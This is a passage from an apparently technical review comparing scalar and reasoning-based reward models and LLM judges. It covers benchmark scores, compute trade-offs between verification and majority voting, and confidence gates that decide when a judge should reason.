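As the worked example showed, reasoning adds relatively little compute when the answers are long. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 reward models on such answers. In four of the benchmark's five sections, the model must pick the best of four answers. The fifth has pairs of mathematical solutions, one right and one wrong, averaging about 6,000 tokens each.

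Scalar models do well overall. A 3-billion-parameter model from Skywork-Reward-V2 comes first with 74.9 percent, just ahead of GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Its lead depends on the question-answering section, where it scores 87.5 percent and no model outside the Skywork-Reward-V2 series scores above 62. A gap this large could come from overlap with the training data, so the first place may be weak evidence of the model's accuracy.

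On the mathematics section, most scalar models score around 70 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the best score and is the only generative model above 90, although Huang and colleagues write that generative models reach that level. Claude Opus 4 scores 80.1 and GPT-4.1 scores 78.4, about the same as the small Skywork model's 78.7. The ability to generate text is evidently not enough for a high score.

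In another test, Huang and colleagues inserted false or harmful statements into answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. GPT-4o missed more of them in longer answers, especially those in the middle. An 8-billion-parameter scalar model was less affected by length, but it was best at finding errors near the end. These results concern one model of each kind, and GPT-4o is not a trained reasoning judge.

### Why scores from different papers are hard to compare

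The same model can get quite different scores in different papers. Chen and colleagues report 91.4 percent on RewardBench and 79.1 on RM-Bench for the 32-billion-parameter judge they built from Qwen2.5, and Wu and colleagues use these figures. Zhu and colleagues report 89.0 and 73.1 for the same judge. The 6-point difference on RM-Bench is nearly as large as the gain from reasoning in F/S-RM. Even within the CAMEL paper, CAMEL scores 81.9 percent on RM-Bench in one table and 84.9 in another with the gate at the same setting.

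Reported scores for scalar models also vary between papers. On RewardBench 2, the two 8-billion-parameter scalar models mentioned above score 6 to 7 points lower in the table by Huang and colleagues than in the one by Wang, Wang and colleagues. The two tables differ by less than 2 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a generative model. The choice of table can therefore change which kind of model seems better on this benchmark.

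JudgeBench scores are also counted in different ways. The 8-billion-parameter judge from *J1* scores 42.0 percent in the tables of both Wu and Zhu, probably because a pair counts only if the judge is right in both orders. Wu and colleagues' breakdown of the F/S-RM results covers 700 cases, twice the number of pairs, so it seems to count each order separately. This makes F/S-RM easier to compare with scalar models, but not with *J1*. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so a single score has a standard error of about 2.4 points, more than the gap between F/S-RM 8B and the Skywork model of the same size.

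RewardBench may overstate the accuracy of scalar models in particular. Wu and colleagues note that in the benchmark's mathematics problems, the preferred answer often puts the final result in a box, while the rejected one puts it after a heading. A model can learn to recognize the box without checking the mathematics. INF-ORM scores 99.1 percent on RewardBench's reasoning section. On RM-Bench, where right and wrong answers come in the same styles, it scores only 65.6 percent on mathematics and 56.8 percent on code.

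Judges can also reach correct verdicts through faulty reasoning. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared judges' criticisms with those that people had written about the same pairs. The criticism missed or misstated the main point in 26 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 44 percent of those from a 7-billion-parameter *RM-R1* judge. Rewarding better criticism in training raised the smaller RM-NLHF model's average from 61.6 to 63.4 percent, with gains on all seven benchmarks, so some of the compute that current judges use for reasoning is probably wasted.

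## Checking answers or sampling more of them on a fixed budget

A developer can get better answers from a language model by sampling several solutions to each problem and keeping one. A judge can help choose, but the compute it uses could instead generate more solutions. On mathematics problems with a small budget, taking the most common answer from a larger number of solutions works better than using a reasoning judge. The reasoning judge becomes worthwhile at a budget of about 35 solutions in one study and about 1,000 in another. A small scalar model helps at much smaller budgets because checking adds only about 2 percent to the compute used to generate solutions.

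### The budget and the ways of choosing

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, use models of the same size to write the solutions and to judge them, so they can measure the total budget in solutions. If each of $S$ solutions gets $V$ judgments, and a judgment is $\lambda$ times as long as a solution, the total is

$$C = S\,(1 + \lambda V)$$

With $\lambda = 2$, generating eight solutions with four judgments each uses as much compute as generating 72 solutions without judgments. The formula counts only generated tokens. If the system caches the input, reading each solution adds about one more unit, which is a small share of the total when each solution gets many judgments.

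The simplest way to choose is majority voting, also called self-consistency, which takes the final answer that most solutions reach. (The votes here are solutions, not repeated judgments of the same case.) Best-of-$N$ takes the solution with the highest score from a scalar model or a judge. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all solutions with the same answer and takes the answer with the highest total. Montgomery and colleagues also test pessimistic verification, which averages the scores for each answer $a$ and subtracts a penalty if few solutions support it:

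$$\text{value}(a) = \bar{r}_a - \alpha\,\frac{\ln N}{n_a + 1}$$

Here $\bar{r}_a$ is the average score, $n_a$ is the number of solutions with that answer, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The table shows an invented case with eight solutions and three different answers:

| Answer | Scores | Votes | Highest score | Total score | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 | 4 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 0.39 |
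| 17 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 3 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.43 |

Majority voting picks 42, best-of-$N$ picks 5, and the two combined methods pick 17.

### When a reasoning judge starts to pay

Singhi and colleagues' main experiment uses Llama 3.1 8B on 128 problems from MATH. To get a better judge, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on checks written by GPT-4o, which could see the reference solutions. They collected about 120,000 such checks and kept only those with the correct verdict. The judge can write up to 2,048 tokens and the solver up to 1,024, so $\lambda$ is 2.

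With 32 judgments per solution, best-of-$N$ matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions, but each solution and its judgments took 65 units of compute, so the total was about 16 times as high. Even with the best split between solutions and judgments, matching majority voting took 8 times as much compute. Majority voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions. If the factor of 8 is relative to that point, using the judge becomes worthwhile at a compute budget of about 1,000 solutions.

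The other experiments followed the same pattern. The last two columns show how much more compute the judge needed than majority voting, first to match its best result and then to beat it.

| Solver and judge | Task | To match | To beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned judge | MATH | 8× | 128× for a 3.8% gain |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned judge | AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× for nearly double |
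| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned judge | MATH | 64× | 512× for a 5.4% gain |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted judge | MATH | 4× | 64× for a 1.7% gain |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted judge | GPQA | not given | 256× for a 2.5% gain |
| QwQ-32B, prompted judge | AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× for a 2.5% gain |

The test sets are small, so the factors are rough. The gain is at most five problems on MATH with Llama 3.1 8B, and at most two out of 64 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The judge helps most on hard problems, with relative gains of up to 30 percent at the hardest level of MATH. This makes sense because majority voting fails when only a few solutions reach the right answer, while a judge can still find it.

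Better judgments reduce the compute needed to reach a given accuracy. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter judge needed up to 16 times less than the same model with only a prompt. Both are reasoning judges, so the saving reflects better reasoning and doesn't show how reasoning compares with scalar scoring. The figure also excludes the compute for GPT-4o's checks.

Singhi and colleagues then measured how the best split changes as the budget $C$ grows. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best number of solutions grew as $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of judgments per solution as $C^{0.39}$. With ten times the budget, the best split should therefore have about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many judgments of each. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) tested an adapted version of this rule and several other fixed rules on seven benchmarks. Each rule fell at least 2.5 percentage points short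 of the best allocation in at least one setting. Choosing the split from a small labelled sample of the task came within 0.8 points of the best allocation in every setting.

In a more recent experiment, neither checking nor voting was clearly more accurate when both used about the same number of tokens. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) tested a system in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* that rewrites a solution as a series of justified steps, has judges check each step, and gives an answer only if they accept the result. On 100 GPQA questions, each attempted three times, it gave an answer in 35 percent of attempts, and 87.6 percent of those answers were right. It wrote about 45,000 tokens per question, enough for 8.5 ordinary solutions. Voting among eight solutions, and answering only the 35 questions with the most agreement, got 82.9 percent right. The 95 percent interval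 for the difference is −8.2 to 18.5 percentage points.

### A small scalar model against a large judge

Montgomery and colleagues compare Heimdall, which has 32 billion parameters, with a scalar model that has 1.5 billion. They trained the scalar model on groups of solutions from ten different models, applying the Bradley-Terry loss to every pair of a correct and an incorrect solution. The solver also has 32 billion parameters and reasons at length before answering.

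These are the scalar model's results with 32 solutions per problem:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority voting | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-32, scalar | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Weighted voting, scalar | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification, scalar | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

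The scalar model alone does worse than majority voting on all three mathematics tests. Combining it with the votes scores 0.5 to 2.5 points higher than majority voting and takes about 2 percent more FLOPs. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so a gain of 2.5 points there is less than one problem.

Heimdall also uses pessimistic verification, so both methods benefit from agreement among the solutions. Writing 32 solutions takes the solver $2.0\times10^{16}$ FLOPs, about two thirds of the compute Heimdall uses to check each of them once. Heimdall got its best results for the compute by checking each solution twice. At that setting, writing and checking one solution takes about as much compute as writing four.

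On AIME 2025, the scalar model was 6.1 points ahead of Heimdall at a budget of $5\times10^{15}$ FLOPs and 2.5 points ahead at $10^{16}$. Heimdall overtook it at $2.2\times10^{16}$. That budget covers about 35 solutions with scalar scores, or eight or nine solutions with two Heimdall checks each.

Measured in time on one H100, the crossover is at 22.5 minutes per problem. By then, the scalar method has about 30 solutions to choose from and Heimdall has about seven. Montgomery and colleagues report that the scalar method can lead by as much as 15.3 points, at a budget of 13.8 minutes. By their timings, that is only long enough to write one solution and check it twice, so Heimdall had nothing to choose from and its accuracy must have been the solver's own 51.9 percent. With two more minutes, enough for four checked solutions, the lead fell to 2.8 points.

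These times are for one problem on an otherwise idle GPU, where four solutions take only 6 percent longer than one. On a server busy with many problems, extra solutions would add more time, so the crossover in minutes would be different.

### Better judgments instead of more candidates

*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It compares reasoning judges that choose among 8 solutions with models that score 64 solutions without writing anything. Some score the whole solution, and others, called process reward models, score each step. The reasoning judges are ordinary reasoning models that were prompted to judge but not trained for it. The table gives average accuracy for three solvers on seven benchmarks in mathematics, code and science. A single solution is right 38.2 percent of the time.

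| Scorer | Best of 8 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 27B scalar, whole solution | 44.8 | 45.4 |
| 7B process reward model | 45.8 | 48.7 |
| 72B process reward model | 48.2 | 50.6 |
| 7B reasoning judge, whole solution | 48.7 | not tested |
| 32B reasoning judge, whole solution | 51.1 | not tested |
| 32B reasoning judge, whole solution and each step | 52.0 | not tested |

The 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge does better with eight solutions than any other scorer does with 64. Most of this advantage comes from judging the solution as a whole. Judging each step as well takes about ten more judgments per solution and adds only 0.9 points.

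Sampling more solutions can reduce accuracy when the scorer is weak. For one 8-billion-parameter process reward model, accuracy fell from 40.2 percent with two solutions to 35.5 percent with 64, which is worse than choosing at random. Each score is the solution's true quality plus an error, and a larger group is more likely to contain a bad solution with a large error in its favor.

Iyengar gives an exact formula for a simple version of this problem, where a judge accepts or rejects each solution and the system submits a random accepted one. Let $p$ be the chance that a solution is right, $\tau$ the share of right solutions that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong ones it accepts. The chance of submitting a right solution from $N$ attempts is

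$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right), \qquad a = \tau p, \quad s = a + f(1-p)$$

As $N$ grows, the success rate approaches $a/s$, the share of accepted solutions that are right. Suppose the solver is right 30 percent of the time and the judge accepts 90 percent of right solutions and 20 percent of wrong ones. The success rate then stays below 66 percent, however many solutions are sampled. If the judge accepts only 5 percent of wrong solutions, four solutions are enough to reach 68 percent.

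Developers can estimate this benefit before running a large experiment. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested 144 combinations of solver and judge, sampling solutions until the judge accepted one, up to a maximum of ten. An estimate from a single round of judgments predicted the improvement well, and did so better with ten attempts than with three.

Repeating judgments helps less than improving them, because judgments often share mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers on a set of 500 MATH problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. Suppose 30 percent of wrong solutions each have an 80 percent chance of fooling a judge, and the judge always rejects the rest. One judgment accepts 24 percent of wrong solutions, but a majority vote over many judgments accepts all 30 percent. If voting raises the acceptance rate for right solutions only from 95 to 100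 percent, a larger share of the accepted solutions are wrong.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

The studies compare reasoning judges with different alternatives, and *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute* doesn't include majority voting. In Montgomery and colleagues' test of a scalar model on AIME 2025, majority voting scored 5.8 points higher than best-of-32. A reasoning judge could therefore beat the best-of-64 results and still lose to majority voting. The coding problems, however, have no final answer to vote on, and the reasoning judges had their clearest advantage there.

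The comparison also depends on the sizes of the solver and the judge. An example calculation in *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute* uses a 70-billion-parameter solver that writes 1,000 tokens and a 7-billion-parameter judge that writes 3,000. A judgment then takes only 0.3 times as much compute as a solution, so eight checked solutions take about as much as ten unchecked ones, and much less than 64. But the experiments also use a 7-billion-parameter solver with a 32-billion-parameter judge. With the same token counts, a judgment then takes almost 14 times as much compute as a solution, and eight checked solutions take as much as 118 unchecked ones. If the judge also checks ten steps per solution, writing 3,000 tokens for each, the eight take as much as about 1,200. The 72-billion-parameter process reward model also takes a lot of compute relative to this smaller solver, so the two methods could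 still use similar amounts, but majority voting would use far less than either.

The quality of the judgments explains much of the difference between the crossovers at 35 and 1,000 solutions. Singhi and colleagues usually needed at least 32 judgments per solution for good results, while Heimdall needed two. Heimdall also counts the votes among solutions, which the best-of-$N$ method used by Singhi and colleagues ignores. Heimdall's crossover came earlier, at 35 solutions, even though it was compared with a scalar model combined with voting, which is a stronger baseline than majority voting alone. Heimdall's solver is four times as large and writes much longer solutions, so the two crossovers happen to be close in FLOPs, at roughly $1.7\times10^{16}$ and $2.2\times10^{16}$.

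The best checking frequency can also depend on how strong the solver is. In *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) used scalar scores to drop weak solutions while the solver was still writing them. With a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, checking every third step reached 88 percent accuracy on MATH problems, while checking every step reached 87.5 percent and used four times the compute. A weaker general-purpose solver did best with a check at every step. At larger budgets, a 7-billion-parameter scorer used every second step did better than a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer used at every step.

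### What carries over to training

In policy training, the judge has to score every answer in the group, and GRPO trains the policy on all of them. Sampling fewer answers to free compute for better judgments therefore also gives the policy less to learn from. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues described earlier, larger groups and repeated scoring gave about the same improvement.

On the other hand, an additional answer takes more compute in training than at test time because the policy also has to be updated on it, and the update takes about three times as many FLOPs as generating the answer. If the judge and policy are the same size, a judgment twice as long as the answer takes as much compute as two answers at test time, but only half as much as one additional answer in training. The difference between training and test time is smaller when measured in GPU time. In the earlier example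 where the policy reasons at length, the update takes only a quarter as long as generation. The crossover budgets therefore don't transfer directly to training, where the same judge could be worth using at a smaller budget.

A judge's mistakes matter more in training than at test time, though. Picking a wrong solution at test time produces one wrong answer, but in training the update makes that kind of answer more probable, so a consistent mistake can shape the policy over many steps. In this sense, the limit set by wrongly accepted answers also applies to training, but Iyengar's formula assumes that the solver stays the same. As the policy changes, it can produce more of the wrong answers that the judge accepts.

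Flawed reasoning that leads to a right answer doesn't lower a test score, but it can do damage in training. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute* reports a manual review of 90 solutions with right final answers in which a reasoning judge had flagged a step. The flagged step was wrong in 44 percent of them. Majority voting can't detect such errors because it uses only the final answers. A judge that reads the steps can detect them, but not reliably. Gupta and colleagues had another language model check the 105 solutions their system had accepted, and it rejected the reasoning in 25 of them although the answer was right.

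Many training prompts also have no final answer to count. Two good essays or two helpful replies rarely match, so majority voting can't serve as a lower-compute alternative to the judge. Where the correct answer is known, as in much mathematics training, a simple program can check the policy's answer against it, and the developer may not need a judge at all. Reasoning judges are therefore most useful for training on tasks that these experiments mostly leave out.

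## Reasoning only on the comparisons that need it

A judge can give a one-token verdict on every comparison and write out its reasoning only when that verdict looks unreliable. The rule that decides when to reason is called a gate. On RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, one published gate matches the accuracy of always reasoning and saves 22.5 percent of the written tokens. Another saves about 45 percent but loses 1.8 points of accuracy. Both save least on the hardest benchmark. Training time falls by less than the token count because each step still has to wait for the slow comparisons.

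### What a gate can save

Every comparison pays for the quick verdict, and a share $p$ of them also pays for reasoning. The expected cost per comparison is therefore

$$E[C] = C_{\text{quick}} + p\,C_{\text{reason}}$$

If one model makes both the quick judgment and the reasoned one, and keeps its key-value cache between them, $C_{\text{quick}}$ is the compute needed to read the input and $C_{\text{reason}}$ is the compute needed to write the output. The table shows this for the 8-billion-parameter judge from the worked example, which reads 1,600 tokens and writes 900, with $p = 0.3$.

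| Measure | Always reasoning | Gated | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 900 | 270 | 70% |
| FLOPs | 4.0 × 10¹³ | 3.0 × 10¹³ | 25% |
| Seconds, idle GPU | 4.3 | 1.3 | 70% |
| GPU-seconds, full batch | 0.12 | 0.05 | 55% |

Even a gate that never asked for reasoning would save only 36 percent of the FLOPs, because the judge still has to read everything.

The saving is smaller if the reasoning comes from a separate model, which must read the input again. With two models of the same size, gating then uses fewer FLOPs than always reasoning only if

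$$p < \frac{T_{\text{out}}}{T_{\text{in}}+T_{\text{out}}}$$

which is 0.36 in the example. A gate that sent on 40 percent of the comparisons would save time but use more arithmetic than no gate at all.

$C_{\text{reason}}$ also has to be the average over only the comparisons that the gate sends on for reasoning, which tend to need longer judgments. In *CAMEL*, the reasoned judgments average about 1,020 tokens when the gate sends on 10 percent of RewardBench and about 750 when it sends on 74 percent.

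For accuracy, let $b$ be the share of all comparisons that the quick verdict gets wrong and reasoning gets right, and $d$ the share where it is the other way round. If the gate sends on a fraction $g$ of the first kind and $h$ of the second, then

$$A_{\text{gated}} = A_{\text{quick}} + g\,b - h\,d$$

Reasoning on every comparison means $g = h = 1$, and a gate that picks comparisons at random has $g = h = p$. Suppose the quick verdict is right 80 percent of the time, $b$ is 12 percent and $d$ is 4 percent. Accuracy is then 88 percent with reasoning on every comparison and 82.4 percent with a random gate at $p = 0.3$. It is 86.8 percent with a gate that sends on the same number of comparisons but selects 70 percent of the fixable errors and 40 percent of the cases that reasoning would spoil. So a gate is worth having only if it selects fixable errors much more often than chance.

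### Gating on the margin between two verdicts

CAMEL, the 14-billion-parameter judge by Zhu and colleagues, measures confidence by how far apart the log probabilities of its two possible verdicts are:

$$c(x) = \big|\log P(\text{A} \mid x) - \log P(\text{B} \mid x)\big|$$

It then works in three steps:

1. Read the comparison, give a first verdict and compute $c(x)$.
2. If $c(x)$ is at least the threshold $\tau$, return the first verdict.
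3. Otherwise write out reasoning, give a second verdict and return that one.

The default threshold is 5, which corresponds to odds of 148 to 1, or a probability of 99.3 percent for the preferred verdict. The F-center question had a margin of 1.62, so CAMEL went on to generate reasoning for it. In another case, a user asks how to build a weapon in the video game Minecraft. CAMEL's first verdict favors the answer that refuses to help, but with a margin of only 0.13. The verdict is reversed after CAMEL generates reasoning that identifies the request as being about a game.

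A judge might learn to write reasoning that merely defends its first verdict. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues included every training pair twice, once with A forced as the first verdict and once with B. The judge then writes its reasoning and a final verdict, and receives a reward of +1 if the final verdict is right and −1 if it is wrong. One of the two forced verdicts is always wrong, so a judge that only repeated them would receive an average reward of zero.

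They call this technique crucial, but their evidence for it is weak. A version trained without forced verdicts averages 82.7 percent when it reasons about everything, against 82.9 for CAMEL. (The other version also trained only on bare verdicts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the forced ones.)

The abstract gives 82.9 percent as CAMEL's accuracy, but that is the variant that always reasons. With the gate at its default setting, the average is 81.1. An appendix gives results at three thresholds:

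| Benchmark | Threshold | Share reasoned | Tokens per comparison | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 3 | 10.2% | 105 | 93.5 |
| RewardBench | 5 | 32.7% | 298 | 94.2 |
| RewardBench | 7 | 74.2% | 560 | 94.3 |
| RM-Bench | 3 | 16.7% | 219 | 81.3 |
| RM-Bench | 5 | 41.3% | 505 | 84.9 |
| RM-Bench | 7 | 76.1% | 784 | 87.2 |
| JudgeBench | 3 | 34.4% | 610 | 65.6 |
| JudgeBench | 5 | 66.1% | 1,114 | 67.1 |
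| JudgeBench | 7 | 89.8% | 1,459 | 66.0 |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 7 adds 260 to 350 tokens per comparison on all three benchmarks. The score rises by 2.3 points on RM-Bench and hardly at all on RewardBench, and it falls on JudgeBench, so no single threshold suits all three.

The appendix's figures differ from those in the paper's main table by 2 to 3 points on all three benchmarks, including RM-Bench, as mentioned earlier. The appendix's error counts imply about 620 JudgeBench cases instead of the usual 350 pairs, which may explain part of the difference on that benchmark. The trends within the appendix are probably more reliable than the absolute figures.

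### Two confidence measures and a trigger word

The gate in F/S-RM, by Wu and colleagues, uses two measures. Intuition confidence is the difference between the probabilities of the two verdicts. Token confidence checks whether the model gives noticeable probability to words that aren't verdicts at all:

$$C^I = \big|P(\text{A}) - P(\text{B})\big|, \qquad C^T = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{w \in \text{top-}k} \log P(w)$$

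The sum runs over the 20 most probable tokens other than A and B. A low $C^T$ means that these tokens are unusually probable, which suggests uncertainty in the model's output. The threshold for each measure is its average over the training examples where the quick verdict was correct. For the 8-billion-parameter judge, the thresholds are 0.642 for intuition confidence and 15.1 for $C^T$. An intuition confidence of 0.642 corresponds to a probability of about 82 percent for one verdict and 18 percent for the other.

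If the gate selects reasoning, it appends the trigger word "tie" to the prompt. The rest of the prompt stays the same, so the system can reuse the whole cache from the quick verdict and process only one new token. This cuts the wait for the first reasoning token from 94 to 36 milliseconds, which hardly matters when the full judgment takes over 20 seconds. Reusing the cache matters more for FLOPs, because the judge doesn't have to process 600 to 1,660 tokens a second time.

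In the paper's formula, reasoning starts only when both measures are below their thresholds, but in the experiments it probably started when *either* measure was low. A gate that requires both conditions should trigger reasoning less often than a gate that requires only one of them, and so save more tokens. On RewardBench, however, the combined gate saves 39 percent, while intuition confidence alone saves 58 percent and token confidence alone saves 43 percent. The same pattern holds on the other benchmarks and for the smaller judge.

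The second measure also adds little. With both measures, the 8-billion-parameter judge averages 84.3 percent over the three benchmarks and saves 22.5 percent of its tokens. With intuition confidence alone, it would average 84.1 percent and save 41 percent of its tokens, almost twice as many.

The table compares each system with a gate that picks the same share of comparisons for reasoning at random. The figures for the random gate are calculated from the scores with reasoning always off and always on. CAMEL's token savings are estimates based on the judgment lengths given earlier.

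| Judge and benchmark | Share reasoned | Tokens saved | Random gate | Actual gate | Change from always reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F/S-RM 8B, RewardBench | 56% | 39% | 90.0 | 92.0 | +0.1 |
| F/S-RM 8B, RM-Bench | 65% | 22% | 85.4 | 87.9 | −0.3 |
| F/S-RM 8B, JudgeBench | 90% | 6% | 71.7 | 73.0 | +0.6 |
| CAMEL, RewardBench | 33% | 60% | 91.3 | 92.4 | −0.4 |
| CAMEL, RM-Bench | 41% | 51% | 78.7 | 81.9 | −2.3 |
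| CAMEL, JudgeBench | 66% | 31% | 69.4 | 69.1 | −2.5 |

The CAMEL and F/S-RM gates both clearly beat chance on RewardBench and RM-Bench. They save the least compute on JudgeBench, where judgments are longest. There, CAMEL's gate does no better than a random one, and F/S-RM's gate sends almost every comparison on to the reasoning step.

By the earlier estimates, F/S-RM 8B uses about 17 trillion FLOPs per comparison for reading and 12 trillion for writing, so writing 22.5 percent fewer tokens reduces the total by only about 9 percent.

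Wu and colleagues also report times for single comparisons on an A100. The gated judge takes 11.9 seconds instead of 21.2 on RewardBench, 16.3 instead of 25.1 on RM-Bench, and 29.0 instead of 32.1 on JudgeBench. These savings of 44, 35 and 9.5 percent almost exactly match the shares of comparisons that skip reasoning. They should be smaller than those shares, because the skipped comparisons would have taken fewer tokens than average (only about 63 percent as many on RM-Bench), so the token savings are the safer guide.

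The gate triggers reasoning when the quick verdict is uncertain, but it doesn't measure whether reasoning would help. On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, F/S-RM 8B uses reasoning on 97 percent of comparisons, although this doesn't improve its accuracy. On RM-Bench's chat section, it uses reasoning on two thirds of comparisons and gains about one point. On JudgeBench's coding questions, it skips reasoning on 29 percent of comparisons and still keeps the full gain of 13 points. A gate that also took the subject into account could probably save more compute.

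### Agreement among parallel answers

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Only When Needed*, propose a gate that doesn't look at probabilities. Their system, E-GRM, samples $M$ short answers in parallel with different sampling settings and measures how many agree:

$$\text{consensus}(x) = \frac{\max_y \text{count}(y)}{M}$$

E-GRM draws five samples and uses an agreement threshold of 0.8, so if at least four samples give the same answer, it returns that answer. Otherwise, it generates $K$ separate chains of reasoning, a small scoring model rates each one between 0 and 1, and E-GRM returns the one with the highest rating. The scoring model learns from rated examples, with a loss that penalizes both inaccurate ratings and pairs ranked in the wrong order.

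The expected cost has more terms than before:

$$E[C] = C_{\text{read}} + M\,C_{\text{short}} + p\,K\,(C_{\text{reason}} + C_{\text{score}})$$

The short samples take little compute, and Xue and colleagues put the consensus check at less than 5 percent of the time for one generation. $K$ has a larger effect on compute. With $K = 4$ and $p = 0.42$, the system writes an average of 1.7 chains per prompt, compared with one for a plain judge that always reasons once.

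On MATH, 58 percent of the problems reportedly need no reasoning, and the gate reduces latency by 62 percent and FLOPs by 49 percent with no loss of accuracy. The latency figure is surprising because skipping reasoning on 58 percent of the problems would save 62 percent of the time only if those problems took longer than average, whereas the comparisons that CAMEL and F/S-RM skip are shorter. The baseline may differ from the gated model in some other way.

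MATH also tests problem solving, and this gate works better for that than for judging. Five samples rarely agree on a wrong number by chance, but a verdict has only two possible values. A judge guessing at random would give the same verdict in at least four of five samples 37.5 percent of the time, and the gate would accept it. Sampling is also unnecessary for one-token verdicts, because a single forward pass gives the exact probabilities that the samples estimate.

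As a judge, E-GRM is about as accurate as *RM-R1*. On RM-Bench, E-GRM scores 70.1 percent with 7 billion parameters, 76.4 percent with 14 billion and 79.2 percent with 32 billion. The corresponding *RM-R1* judges score 70.2, 76.1 and 79.1 percent.

### Sending unfamiliar pairs to a larger judge

The designs described so far use one model for both quick and slow verdicts. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) instead combines an 8-billion-parameter scalar model with DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model. It is also the only one of the four papers for which we can see how the gate works during policy training.

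Their pairwise scalar model reads the prompt with both answers and returns one number, the estimated difference in reward. They chose this form because a difference doesn't depend on where zero is set. An ordinary scalar model's scores have no fixed zero, so disagreement between two such models' scores is a poor measure of uncertainty.

A comparison can be uncertain for two reasons. The answers may be about equally good, so that people would disagree about them too, or the comparison may be unlike anything in the training data. A strong judge helps mainly with the second kind. The margin in CAMEL can't separate the two, so Xu and colleagues use a method that measures unfamiliarity, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). It turns the network's internal state $h$ for a comparison into a list of features with fixed random weights $W$ and offsets $\beta_0$, and computes the raw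 difference $g$ from them:

$$\phi = \sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(Wh + \beta_0), \qquad g = \phi^\top \beta$$

After training, one more pass through the data adds up which combinations of features occurred:

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \kappa I + \sum_i \sigma(g_i)\big(1-\sigma(g_i)\big)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top$$

For a new comparison, the uncertainty $u$ is then

$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^\top \Sigma\,\phi}$$

If the training data contained many comparisons with similar features, $\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi$ is close to zero and $u$ is close to 1. Unfamiliar features make $u$ larger. This takes a single forward pass, and the model's accuracy is less than a point below that of an ordinary pairwise scalar model.

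The gate compares $u$ with a threshold $\bar u$. Below the threshold, the reward difference between answers $i$ and $j$ is $g/u$. Above it, DeepSeek-R1 decides, and the difference is 2 if it prefers $i$, −2 if it prefers $j$, and 0 for a tie. With $K$ answers per prompt, the advantage of answer $i$ is its average difference from the others:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \Delta_{ij}$$

Suppose the scalar model scores four answers half a point apart, with answer 1 highest and answer 4 lowest. Their advantages are 1, 0.33, −0.33 and −1. If the gate sends answers 1 and 2 to DeepSeek-R1, and it ranks answer 2 higher, the first two advantages become 0.17 and 1.17. Each has moved by 0.83, and answer 2 is now first. Since a verdict always counts as 2 points, it can easily outweigh several small differences between scalar scores.

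The next table shows the accuracy when the gate sends the most uncertain comparisons to the reasoning reward model, and when it sends the same number chosen at random.

| Benchmark | Share sent on | By uncertainty | At random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6 | 88.2 |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3 | 92.3 |
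| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1 | 88.1 |

Uncertainty routing uses a little over 40 percent of the calls and gets 86 percent of the possible gain on RewardBench and 69 percent on RM-Bench.

Routing by uncertainty has a smaller advantage over random routing at equal time than at an equal number of judge calls, because the judge takes longer on uncertain comparisons. On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 24.1 percent of comparisons to the judge takes 540 seconds and gives 90.6 percent accuracy. Random routing sends 42.5 percent in 541 seconds and gives 89.1 percent. The lead is 1.5 points at equal time, compared with 2.4 at equal calls. These times depend on the service that hosted DeepSeek-R1, which accepted 200 requests per minute, so they don't measure compute.

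Xu and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on about 19,000 prompts with four answers each. The share of calls is calculated over all six pairs per prompt. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval scores are win rates against an older GPT-4 model, with the AlpacaEval figure corrected for length. MT-Bench scores range from 1 to 10.

| Routing | Share sent on | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
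|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28.1 | 25.4 | 7.65 |
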